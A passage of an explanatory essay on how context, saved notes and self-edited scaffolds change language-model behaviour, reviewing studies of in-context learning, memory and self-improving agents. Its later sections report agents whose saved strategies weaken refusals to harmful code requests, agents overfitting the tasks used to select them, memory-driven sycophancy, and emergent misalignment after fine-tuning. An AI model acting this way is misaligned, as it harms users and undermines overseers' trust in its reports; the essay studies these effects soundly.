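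The arithmetic tasks needed only ten examples. For the invented dictionaries, accuracy fell significantly when the question had a different format from the ones used to compute the change. So a fixed change of weights preserves some of an instruction's effect, but some of it seems to depend on the model having the instruction available at each step. Mazzawi and colleagues, not the model, chose the examples, solved the equations and edited the weights.

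### In-context learning as gradient descent

The idea that a model might be learning inside its fixed weights is older than this identity. In December 2022, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that transformers carry out gradient descent, the standard way of training a model by small changes to its weights, on the examples in their context. For a linear model that predicts y as Mx, one step on N examples changes M by:

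ΔM = −(η/N) × sum of (Mxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

Here η is the step size. If M starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after one step is:

(η/N) × sum of yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

This is what an attention layer without softmax computes. The new input x is the query, each xᵢ is a key, each yᵢ is a value, and the layer sums the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Suppose the context contains the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and η is 0.4. One step of gradient descent gives M = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6. Attention without softmax computes the same prediction directly, as 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, without storing M.

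Von Oswald and colleagues first chose weights by hand to show that a single attention layer without softmax can carry out a step of gradient descent. They then trained such a layer on many different regression problems and found that it behaved almost identically to one step of gradient descent, even on inputs from outside the training range. Deeper versions did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the error. The researchers suggested that language models learn in context by similar means, though they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of the process.

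Von Oswald and colleagues' claim is stronger than the identity because it describes an algorithm that the trained layer carries out, whereas the implicit update exists for any context and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model. Dherin and colleagues write their updates in the form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this part is just algebra. Any sequence of changes to a matrix, including harmful ones, counts as gradient descent if the error measure can be chosen afterwards to fit each step. They recover ordinary gradient descent on prediction error only for attention without softmax and with specially chosen weights.

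Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubted that the account applied to real language models. They objected that the supporting experiments trained models specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models are trained to predict ordinary text and acquire this ability as a by-product. The theory's models also have hand-chosen weights and no softmax, which makes them quite unlike real ones.

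They also object that the sum in the formula above is the same whatever the order of the examples, while real language models can give different answers when the examples are rearranged. This is a strong objection to the simplest version of the account. It is weaker against versions that take a separate step for each example, because their result can also depend on the order. I expect the objection about training to be harder to answer. The fine-tuning comparison by Dherin and colleagues doesn't answer it, because their model was also trained on regression.

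### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A year before von Oswald and colleagues' paper, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) suggested that the examples in a prompt help a model identify a task it already knows. In the paper's example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability. It was trained on many biographies, and to predict their next words it had to infer what kind of document they came from. The same ability lets it infer that the prompt is about nationalities.

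Xie and colleagues call the hidden task or document type a concept. In simplified notation, the model's prediction is an average over all concepts:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Examples change the last term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns equal probability to nationality and occupation, and that each example is four times as probable if the concept is nationality. The probability of nationality is then 80% after one example, 94% after two, and 99.9% after five. The prediction changes even though the probabilities the model assigns to text under each concept stay the same.

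Prompts can mislead a model because their format is unusual. A biography, for example, does not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, predictions still become as accurate as possible if each example reveals more about the task than the format obscures. They also trained small models on artificial text with hidden concepts. These models learned from examples in their prompts, and learned better when the examples were longer or more numerous. The ability mostly disappeared when the researchers removed the concept structure from the training text, which supports their explanation in this setting.

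If Xie and colleagues are right, the examples in a chat select a task the model learned in training rather than teach it a new one. But their proof assumes that the task in the prompt is among the concepts in the training data, so it can't show that real models never go beyond those concepts. The concepts could also be broad enough to include the general task of applying a stated definition, which would cover a notation that a user invents. Experiments with deliberately wrong labels offer evidence on whether models can learn new tasks from a prompt, and their results differ with the size of the model.

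### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing both accounts. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* and *Softmax ≥ Linear* both appeared in October 2025, and the full title of the second proposes that transformers may learn to classify by a form of gradient descent. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops the Bayesian account for large language models, where earlier work had mostly used toy problems. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists the two accounts side by side, and Goldwaser and colleagues describe them as complementary.

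The Bayesian and gradient descent accounts can both be right about the same model. The Bayesian account describes which prediction the model should make, and gradient descent is one way to compute it. For linear regression, work cited in *Context Collapse* found that transformers' outputs closely matched both gradient descent and ridge regression, a method that penalises large coefficients. Ridge regression gives the Bayesian answer if the coefficients and the noise follow bell curves. The implicit update isn't evidence for one account over the other, because it exists whatever method the model uses.

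### Two meanings of "modify"

Modifying a model can mean changing how it turns the next input into an output, and in this sense context modifies a model even when its weights are frozen. A frozen model with a context can act exactly as a model with modified weights would without it. The equivalence also holds for individual neurons. After a new instruction, a neuron that responded to one range of numbers may respond to another, and its output is the same as if someone had rewritten its row of W.

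The context also includes the model's own writing. When Goldwaser and colleagues absorbed the unfinished forecast into the weights, they treated the model's earlier words as a cause of changes to its later behaviour. In this sense, a model that writes down a rule and then follows it has helped to modify itself, for as long as the rule stays in the context.

Modifying a model can also mean changing its stored weights, which context does not do. Dherin and colleagues stress that the modified computation "is never performed on the hardware". The implicit change cannot be assigned to particular weights, because infinitely many updates would produce the same output. Goldwaser and colleagues note that, in theory, updating the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context. They also caution that their proof does not imply that a transformer runs a learning algorithm of this kind.

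Every context corresponds to some change of weights for the current token, but there may be changes of weights that no context can imitate. Fine-tuning may therefore be able to produce behaviour that no prompt can.

An implicit update also doesn't have to be an improvement. The same formula gives a U for a false statement in the prompt as for a helpful correction. When a user asks for no em dashes, the update might lower the dash's score at every token, or it might do almost nothing. The identity guarantees only that some change of weights would have had the same effect as the request, so experiments are needed to find out whether the request works.

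## Experiments on what models pick up from a conversation

When a model starts following a rule after a few examples, it may have learned the rule from them, or it may have used them to select a rule it had already learned in training. Its answers alone often don't show which happened. If a user labels three film reviews as positive or negative and a chatbot then labels a fourth correctly, it may have worked out the labelling from the examples, but it could probably have judged the review without them.

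To distinguish what a model picks up from a conversation from what it learned in training, researchers write examples that contradict its training or have no counterpart in it. They might attach the wrong labels to reviews, replace the labels with meaningless symbols, or make up a whole system of rules. If the model does equally well with wrong labels, it must be relying on its training. It can follow a made-up rule only by getting at least the details from its context.

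### Wrong labels and meaningless labels

Early evidence suggested that models relied mostly on their training. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, including GPT-3, 16 examples of each task. The tasks included judging the sentiment of a text and answering multiple-choice questions. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a positive review might be labeled "negative", scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Even when every label was wrong, some models kept over 90% of the benefit of having examples, though GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10%.

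Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered most of the models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the text. The models seemed to use the examples mainly to identify the kind of text involved and the allowed answers. Using more than eight examples also helped very little, which would be odd if the models were learning the task from them.

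In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues distinguished task recognition, where the examples help a model identify a task it learned in training, from task learning, where the model learns a new pairing of inputs and labels from the examples. They tested models with 350 million to 175 billion weights on 16 datasets, using correct labels, random labels, or arbitrary numbers that stood for the categories. When they used numbers, they removed all descriptions of the task and changed which number stood for which category from prompt to prompt, so 0 could mean positive in one prompt and negative in the next.

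With random labels, the models did about equally well regardless of size or number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With arbitrary numbers as labels, small models did poorly, but performance rose steeply with model size and number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and Meta's OPT-66B did as well with arbitrary numbers as with correct labels. Small models were therefore mostly recognising tasks, while large ones could also learn a new pairing of inputs and labels. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

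The two abilities also seem to compete. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both throughout pre-training and found that models learned less well from examples when the competition was stronger.

### Whether a new pairing is a new heuristic

Pan and colleagues point out a weakness in their own evidence. A model that learns that 0 means a bad review could already distinguish good reviews from bad ones. It may be mapping the numbers back to concepts from its training, which would be an advanced form of task recognition.

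Some researchers go further and treat all in-context learning as selection. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that models can learn efficiently from examples if their training data is a mixture of hidden tasks, and concluded that in this setting a model identifies a task more than it learns one. Their proof, like the one by Xie and colleagues, assumes that the task was in the training data. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) argues that because examples leave the weights unchanged, any ability they bring out must already have been in the model.

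That argument is too broad, because it would also imply that a model already knew the rules of a card game invented after it was trained. It is more useful to ask which parts of the behaviour came from training and which came from the context.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) shows most clearly that almost everything a model knows about a language can come from the context. The researchers trained a transformer on artificial sequences that contained no natural language, then gave it text in various languages and measured how well it predicted each next byte. With no context, it did no better than guessing among the 256 possible bytes, an uncertainty of 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of a language, the uncertainty had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. When the context contained numerals, the same model learned to count, compare quantities and add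 approximately.

This model could not have learned any words of a human language in training, which gave it only a general ability to find patterns in sequences. It is unusual, however, because its developers trained it specifically to find such patterns. Commercial chatbots are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so much more of what they do after a few examples could come from training.

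### Made-up rules

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on nine tasks with artificial inputs, such as strings of arbitrary symbols. Most tasks were yes-or-no questions, which a model could get about half right by guessing. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the entries, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 95%.

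| Task | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Phi-3.5 | Mixtral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the string contain the sequence abcabb? | 96% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Does the string have an even number of zeros? | 76% | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| Is the second half the first half reversed? | 71% | 77% | 54% | 55% |
| Do these moves lead through the maze? | 70% | 61% | 66% | 60% |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 18% | 20% | 15% | 20% |

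These are each model's best scores across several ways of writing the prompt. The models essentially mastered the first task, but Phi-3.5 and Mixtral were barely better than chance at spotting reversals. The vending machine task was the only one that required a number rather than a yes or no, and the models hardly improved on it with more examples.

On average, accuracy peaked with 50 to 100 examples, far more than most users would type into a chat. With that many, replacing the instructions with random words made little difference, so the models were clearly using the examples. But accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the examples, especially when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step. A model might therefore pick up a pattern that happens to hold in the examples instead of the rule that generated them. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets a mathematical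 definition of learning but isn't a robust form of it.

Rearranging the same examples changed average accuracy only slightly. This weakens the objection that the order of examples matters in real models but not in the simplest gradient descent account. It doesn't remove the objection, because a model's individual answers can change without affecting its average accuracy.

Users more often explain a rule than give 50 examples of it. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of fictional languages to several models, including GPT-4o and versions of Qwen, OLMo and Llama, without showing any sample sentences. They chose rules that conflict with common patterns in ordinary text, so a model that only imitated those patterns would tend to get them wrong. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched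 the answer key exactly, but the models still tended to drift back towards familiar wording. The results are preliminary, and the researchers claim only that models can sometimes follow such rules, not that they do so reliably.

### Tests on more recent models

Newer models still often fail when they have to learn a lot from their context at once. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 long contexts, many of them fictional, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a made-up product. GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models tested, solving 23.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the average was 17.2%. Without the context, the success rate was under 1%, so the tasks depended on it.

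These low scores partly reflect strict marking. An answer counted as correct only if it met all of a task's criteria, and tasks had 16.6 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. A model that failed a task may therefore still have learned something from its context.

The models did worst on tasks where they had to infer laws from data or work out how a simulated environment behaved, averaging about 6 points lower than on tasks that stated the rules. Telling GPT-5.1 to reason for longer raised its overall score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

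Everyday material is no easier. *CL-bench Life* (2026) tested ten models on material such as messy group chats and records of people's habits, and the best model solved 19.3% of the tasks. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) used text games to test whether models can work out rules. The models showed some ability to do this, but it varied considerably between tasks. Models that were better at stating the rules also tended to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. Some of the models' success may have come from copying a similar earlier example.

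If a model only copied an example, the context would still have changed its behaviour, but the model wouldn't have gained a rule that it could apply to new cases. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, 2025) places in-context learning somewhere between memorisation of the training data and a separate symbolic algorithm.

### What happens inside the model

Researchers have also traced how examples affect a model's activations. Each attention layer contains several heads, which run the query, key and value calculation in parallel and can focus on different tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains "Zorp Quil" and later "Zorp" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Quil". Other heads produce a task vector, also called a function vector, which carries a compact description of the task in the examples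 to the point where the model answers.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, worked out how parts like these work together in three open models, each with three to four billion weights. Their prompts contained up to 12 sentences in two categories, such as pleasant and unpleasant experiences, with made-up labels like "foo" and "bar". The model then had to label a new sentence.

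As the model reads the examples, about 20 heads in its middle layers copy the category of each sentence to the label that follows it, so that "foo" is stored together with "pleasant" in the label's activations. When the model reaches the new sentence, about 90 heads in the upper layers find labels stored with the same category and copy them into the answer.

Gao and Gao used activation patching between pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect. In one test, they swapped the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout. In Qwen3-4B, copying only the value vectors at the labels in nine of the upper layers reproduced 86% of the swap's effect. The labels' identities are therefore stored mostly in those vectors.

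In another test, they replaced one example sentence with a sentence from the other category and kept its label. This reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 2.87 nats, a logarithmic unit in which 2 nats is a factor of about seven. Copying only the key vectors at the labels in those layers produced 2.35 nats of that reduction. Using a different sentence from the same category changed the preference by just 0.08 nats. The model was therefore using the sentence's category and ignoring its other details.

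The model doesn't retrieve a label in this way until some label has appeared in the prompt at least twice. Before that, the upper-layer heads mostly attend to the beginning of the prompt, and neither answer gets an advantage. About two dozen other heads suppress the most recent label. Disabling them biased the model towards whichever label appeared last.

In this simple kind of learning, the category comes from training, because the model already distinguishes pleasant experiences from unpleasant ones. The link between the category and "foo" comes from the examples and exists only in the activations computed from them. No stored weights change, although Dherin and colleagues' identity implies that some temporary weight change would have the same effect.

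The circuit may also help explain why random labels did so little harm in the 2022 experiments. When Gao and Gao used meaningful words as labels, some of the model's preference still depended on the examples and passed through the same kinds of heads. The rest depended on the meanings of the words and bypassed the circuit. A model with both routes could still answer sensibly when the examples were mislabeled.

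The findings don't yet extend to most of what people do with chatbots. Gao and Gao did not study instructions or long-form writing, so their work doesn't explain how a model follows a request to avoid em dashes. The same parts appeared in versions of one model family with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and the heads that retrieved labels in the base model still did so after it was further trained to follow instructions. However, these results don't establish that the same heads do the same job in a much larger commercial model.

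### The same material in the weights

Fine-tuning can put a rule into a model's weights, so that the model can apply it without examples in the context. That rule can then conflict with one in the context. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) tested this with invented people and cities. One prompt contained the statement that Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg, followed by a question about where Cxx1h lives. The original model answered correctly with near certainty, but a fine-tuned version gave Kjheergg a probability of only 16% and a different city 64%. For some other names, the fine-tuned model still answered with the city given in the prompt.

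A habit from training can be strong enough to override a clear instruction. This could explain why ChatGPT at one time kept using em dashes after users asked it to stop, though no published experiment has tested that explanation.

Fine-tuning also works better than examples in the context when a task reverses the usual meaning of its labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which the model reads a series of steps and decides whether they lead back to the starting point, but with the labels flipped, so that the correct answer was "No" when they did. Examples in the context worked very poorly, while fine-tuning worked much better, especially when combined with examples.

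In some tests, models have generalised more robustly from material in their context than from fine-tuning on the same material.

Changing a model's weights can also affect behavior unrelated to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they also began to misbehave in areas unrelated to programming. This didn't happen when the examples included a harmless reason for the code, such as a lesson on computer security. The models had evidently learned something broader than how to write bad code, and what they learned depended on the apparent purpose of the examples. Starting a new chat can't undo this change, because every chat uses the same altered weights.

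### What happens in longer conversations

A model can stop following a rule in its context even if nobody withdraws it. In CL-bench, all the models solved fewer tasks as their inputs got longer, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the steepest decline, of more than 20% between the shortest and longest inputs. The longer inputs may also have come with harder tasks, so length may not have caused all of the decline. Dou and colleagues found that at least 55% of each model's failures involved ignoring part of the context, and at least 60% involved misusing it.

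In one task, Gemini 3 Pro received the documentation for a fictional drone delivery system and a request to launch an urgent delivery using an override function that didn't exist. The model correctly refused to use the function, but its plan left out the airspace clearance request that the same documentation required. So a model can follow one rule from its context and miss another in the same answer, and a user who checks only the first would think the model had learned both.

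More context can also help. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether AI systems improve with experience across sequences of related tasks. The highest-ranked system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the earlier tasks simply kept in its context. Its average gain was 0.241 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 0.189 for GPT-5.4 used the same way.

A chatbot's tone or opinions might shift during a long conversation for a related reason. Its own replies become part of the context, so a few replies in a certain style can make the next one more likely to match. The user may notice a gradual change in personality without having asked for one in any single message.

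All these effects disappear in a new session, unless the product carries over text from earlier chats. The experiments rely on this. Pan and colleagues drew a new pairing of numbers and categories for every prompt. If the models had kept the old pairings, earlier prompts would have interfered with later ones, and the largest models would have been unlikely to match the scores they got with correct labels.

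### Trying this with a released chatbot

A user can run a small version of these experiments by showing a chatbot several examples of each made-up label, then testing it on items that look quite different from the examples. Made-up labels work better than labelling film reviews "positive" and "negative", which the chatbot can do without any examples. If it labels the new items correctly, it has picked up from the chat which label goes with which category, although the categories themselves probably came from its training.

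The user can then open a temporary chat without personalisation and give the chatbot the same items without the examples. It should have no basis for choosing a label. It will still get some right by chance, but consistent success over many items would suggest that the pairing had reached the chatbot some other way, or that the user had picked labels whose meaning it could guess.

Most chatbots will probably pass the first test and fail the second, as expected from the experiments on frozen models. A user who sees this result has good reason to think the examples caused the change, but can't see a commercial model's activations and so can't tell whether it used a circuit like the one Gao and Gao found. Success with two made-up labels is also weak evidence about whether the chatbot will remember a complicated set of instructions fifty messages later.

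## Assistants and agents that save text for later sessions

A chatbot that picks up a rule in one conversation loses it in the next, unless the software saves the rule as text and supplies it again. When the model itself decides what to save, its choices affect how it behaves in later sessions, although its weights don't change. Some systems also let the model edit its own instructions or the program that runs it.

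### One rule in two sessions

When a model finishes a task or a user corrects it, the software prompts the model to decide whether anything is worth keeping, and the model writes a note. The note could be a fact about the user, a rule to add to the model's own instructions, or a skill, which is a reusable set of steps or piece of code for one kind of task. The software stores the note in a file or database. In a later session, it adds some or all of the stored text to the context, and the same weights produce a different answer.

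An agent is a system that uses a model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold consists of the prompts, the saved memory, the tools, and the code that controls when and how the system uses the model. Saving a note changes Σ but not θ.

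Costa (2025), in *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping*, gives an example from his work as a support engineer for Adobe's online shop software. In one shop, php-fpm processes were using too much memory. The model attributed this to cron jobs, which are scheduled background tasks. Costa told it that cron jobs run on a different program, php-cli, and that php-fpm only serves web traffic. After the session, a model read the transcript and proposed adding this as a rule to the system's instructions. When Costa simulated the same problem in a new session, the model's first reply correctly attributed it to a high number of web requests.

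The model wrote the rule, but the knowledge in it came from Costa. Since the second session repeated the first problem, it doesn't show whether the model could apply the rule to a different one. Costa also doesn't report repeating the session without the rule, so the model might have given the right answer by chance. Running the session several times with the rule and several times without it would have shown whether the rule was responsible.

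Editing the instructions in Costa's method doesn't change any stored weights, despite the method's name, which refers to the implicit updates that Dherin and colleagues described. Costa's design includes an optional later step that trains the accumulated rules into the weights.

### What a model can edit without approval

ChatGPT and Claude can add to their saved memory without the user approving each entry. Agents vary more in what they can rewrite. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. Hermes Agent can rewrite its skills and memory, SkillClaw only its skills, and EvoAgentX its skills and prompts. None of the three rewrites the code that routes messages and keeps track of sessions.

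MOSS revises the code of OpenClaw, an agent that people use through apps such as Slack and Discord. It scans recent conversations for poor replies, which users can also flag. It passes these failures to a separate coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which diagnoses the problem and edits the code. MOSS then runs the new version on the same failed tasks in isolated copies. If the results are good enough, it asks the user to approve the finished version, rather than each edit, before replacing the running program. It restores the old version if the new one fails a health check.

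After one such cycle, OpenClaw's average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61. This is weak evidence of how OpenClaw would do on other tasks, because four is a very small sample and MOSS evaluates each new version on the failures it was written to fix.

Costa's system needs less approval. A proposed rule takes effect immediately, and the system then compares users' ratings, from one to five stars, before and after the change. It keeps the rule if

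new average ≥ old average + 0.05, and p ≤ 0.05

where p is the probability of seeing an improvement at least this large if the rule made no difference. If the rule fails, the model gets one chance to repair it before the system restores the earlier instructions. An administrator can also veto a change afterwards.

This is less strict than it looks, because the system made 80 updates in about 300 sessions, or one every four sessions, and a few ratings can't reliably detect a small improvement. If ratings typically vary by about one star, detecting a gain of 0.05 would take thousands of them. Costa's judgement probably did more than the statistical test to keep the rules accurate. In the early stages, he rolled back about a quarter of the changes.

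Costa reports that he resolved 120 support tickets in his first month with the system, working mornings only, compared with an average of 50 a month working full time without AI. Some of that gain may have come from having a chatbot at all, so the comparison doesn't show how much the saved rules helped. His figures for the model's first suggestions are more relevant. They were useful about two times in ten before the model had specialised instructions, and nine times in ten on performance problems afterwards. But Costa was the only operator, he judged the suggestions himself, and the tickets before and after were different.

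### Better notes or more attempts

A system that keeps notes usually also has a longer prompt and does more computation per question, and either could improve its answers. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) controls for both.

Their system gives a model a series of questions and lets it keep a set of notes. In the basic version, each round has two steps:

answerᵢ = Gen(questionᵢ, notesᵢ)

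notesᵢ₊₁ = Cur(notesᵢ, questionᵢ, answerᵢ)

Gen is the model answering a question, and Cur is the same model prompted to update the notes. Cur can add a strategy that seems to have worked, rewrite an old one, or delete a heuristic that now looks faulty. The model has no access to the correct answers, so it has to judge its own work. In another version, the system also looks up the three most similar earlier questions and has the model revise its notes before answering.

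The clearest success was on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). OpenAI's GPT-4o normally did the arithmetic without writing a program and solved 10% of the puzzles. When it could save notes, it wrote a Python program early in the series that tried every combination, saved it, and reused it on later puzzles. It solved 99% with the version that looks up earlier questions.

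To find out how much of this came from the notes, the researchers used the same longer prompt, which encourages the model to run code, but kept the notes empty.

| Model and task | Ordinary prompt | Longer prompt, empty notes | Longer prompt with notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 10% | 19% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Game of 24 | 12% | 10% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, AIME 2020–24 | 9.8% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
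| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME 2020–24 | 6.7% | 30.1% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA Diamond | 59.6% | 60.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro engineering | 53.2% | 51.6% | 51.2% |

The last column is for the version that looks up earlier questions. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a set of professional-level multiple-choice questions.

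The notes account for 80 of the 89 points GPT-4o gained on the Game of 24. They matter much less on AIME. Claude's score rose sixfold on that test, but the longer prompt accounts for over two thirds of the gain, and for almost all of GPT-4o's. Suzgun and colleagues attribute Claude's improvement on AIME to the insights it retained, which overstates the effect of the notes.

Claude scored no higher when the researchers had it answer each question from the 2024 and 2025 competitions three times with the ordinary prompt and took the most common answer. It scored 23.3% and 6.7%, the same as with one attempt, compared with 50.0% and 36.7% with the basic version of the notes. The notes therefore helped in a way that simple repetition didn't. A vote can't help much when a model is usually wrong, so other ways of using extra attempts, such as checking each answer, might work better.

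Keeping everything was also worse than keeping selected notes. On AIME 2024, GPT-4o's score fell from 20.0% to 6.7% when its context contained all the earlier questions and answers. Newer models may perform better with a full history, since the top system on Snorkel AI's Continual Learning Bench kept everything.

Notes can make a model worse. With the basic version, GPT-4o scored 44.0% on engineering, nine points lower than with an ordinary prompt. Suzgun and colleagues warn that a bad heuristic in the notes can spread errors to all similar questions. They also found that models sometimes replaced the old notes with a remark that the previous content was preserved. The smaller GPT-4o mini gained little because too few of its answers were right. The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o1 showed little or inconsistent improvement.

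In the Game of 24, the notes changed GPT-4o's default method to writing a search program. A default method is a heuristic in the sense used here, and GPT-4o chose this one without help from a person. The ability wasn't new, since GPT-4o could already write such a program and a user could have asked it to. Claude had the same opportunity but kept doing the arithmetic itself.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

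A coding agent can edit its scaffold in the same way as any other program. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built an agent that does this, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of its work. In each round, the best version so far looks through the results of earlier versions, thinks of an improvement, and edits its own code. The researchers then test the new version and start again. They define the best version as the one with the highest utility:

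U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

Cost and time are measured per problem. If the agent reaches 300 seconds, the program stops it and halves its utility. An edit can therefore raise the utility by making the agent cheaper or faster, even if the agent solves no more problems than before.

At first the agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. It soon wrote itself tools for editing part of a file, and later one for finding where a piece of code is defined. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, its score on 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The score was 47% after round 9, 27% after round 13 and 51% at the end. With 50 questions, chance can easily move a score by seven points, so the individual steps mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

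The final version scored higher even though, averaged over all the benchmarks, the cost per problem fell from $1.91 to $1.70 and the time from 130 to 115 seconds. The agent did process more text. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit probably lowered the starting score, so some of the improvement may come from finishing in time, which matters in practice but is less impressive than finding better solutions.

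The agent improved much less on mathematics and science questions. It mostly passed these to another model, o3-mini, which already did well on its own. Some of the agent's additions may have disrupted o3-mini's reasoning.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers measured the improvement on the same questions they used to choose between versions. An agent can do better on those questions without becoming better at programming in general.

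*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with two newer systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of versions of an agent and uses their benchmark scores to decide which to develop further. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges a version by how well its descendants perform. Both chose between versions using 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The researchers then tested the finished agents on those tasks and on two other sets of programming problems, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout.

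The paper also tests its own method, ELITE, which never scores new versions on tasks. The agent writes seven separate changes to the same starting code, compares them, and combines the ones that work well together. A fixed program checks only that the result runs and has the parts it needs. In one case, the agent combined a change that let it read a command's full output with another that showed whether the command had succeeded.

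| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting version | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE without the checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

DGM gained almost 27 points on the tasks it used for selection and nothing on the others. It had run candidate agents on the selection tasks 810 times, so it had probably found changes specific to those tasks. In a single run with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, DGM gained six points on SWE-bench Verified but nothing on Polyglot.

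ELITE's gains carried over better. Each DeepSeek score is an average of three runs, but the researchers were comparing their own method with rival systems and used only subsets of the benchmarks, so an independent test would be useful. When they also tried ELITE with Claude Opus 5.5 and an established coding agent, scores rose from 70% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot, so the method doesn't work only on weak agents.

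Without the checks, the agent ended up worse than it started on all three benchmarks. Even with the checks, one of the seven changes in an early round of one run produced an agent that solved only 3.3% of the tasks. Evidently, a model's edits to its own code can be very harmful, and something outside the model has to catch the bad ones.

### When saved notes make an agent less safe

An agent's notes can improve its work while making it less cautious. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls harmful change of this kind misevolution. In one experiment, researchers had SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the largest Qwen3-Coder model, distil strategies from its experience, then gave it requests for harmful code with and without those strategies in its context. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell by 45%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

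The weights were the same in both cases, so the saved strategies must have weakened the refusals. These figures alone don't show whether the strategies' content did this or whether any long text about coding would have had the same effect. Either way, someone who tested the agent only when it was new would have misjudged how it behaved later.

The researchers also describe agents exploiting simple heuristics that their memory associates with past success. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, gives the example of a user who reports that caffeine relieves headaches. The agent saves this because the user seems pleased, and may then recommend caffeine when it is unsafe, even though nobody intended any harm. The user's immediate satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the advice is good, as it was with the thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

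Saved details about a person can also affect how readily a model agrees with them, as researchers at Penn State and MIT found in a study of 38 people over two weeks. The study is small, but it shows that a saved note can affect a model's responses on subjects the note doesn't mention. OpenAI similarly found that saved memories made GPT-4o more sycophantic in some cases.

### Whether the model has changed or only its input

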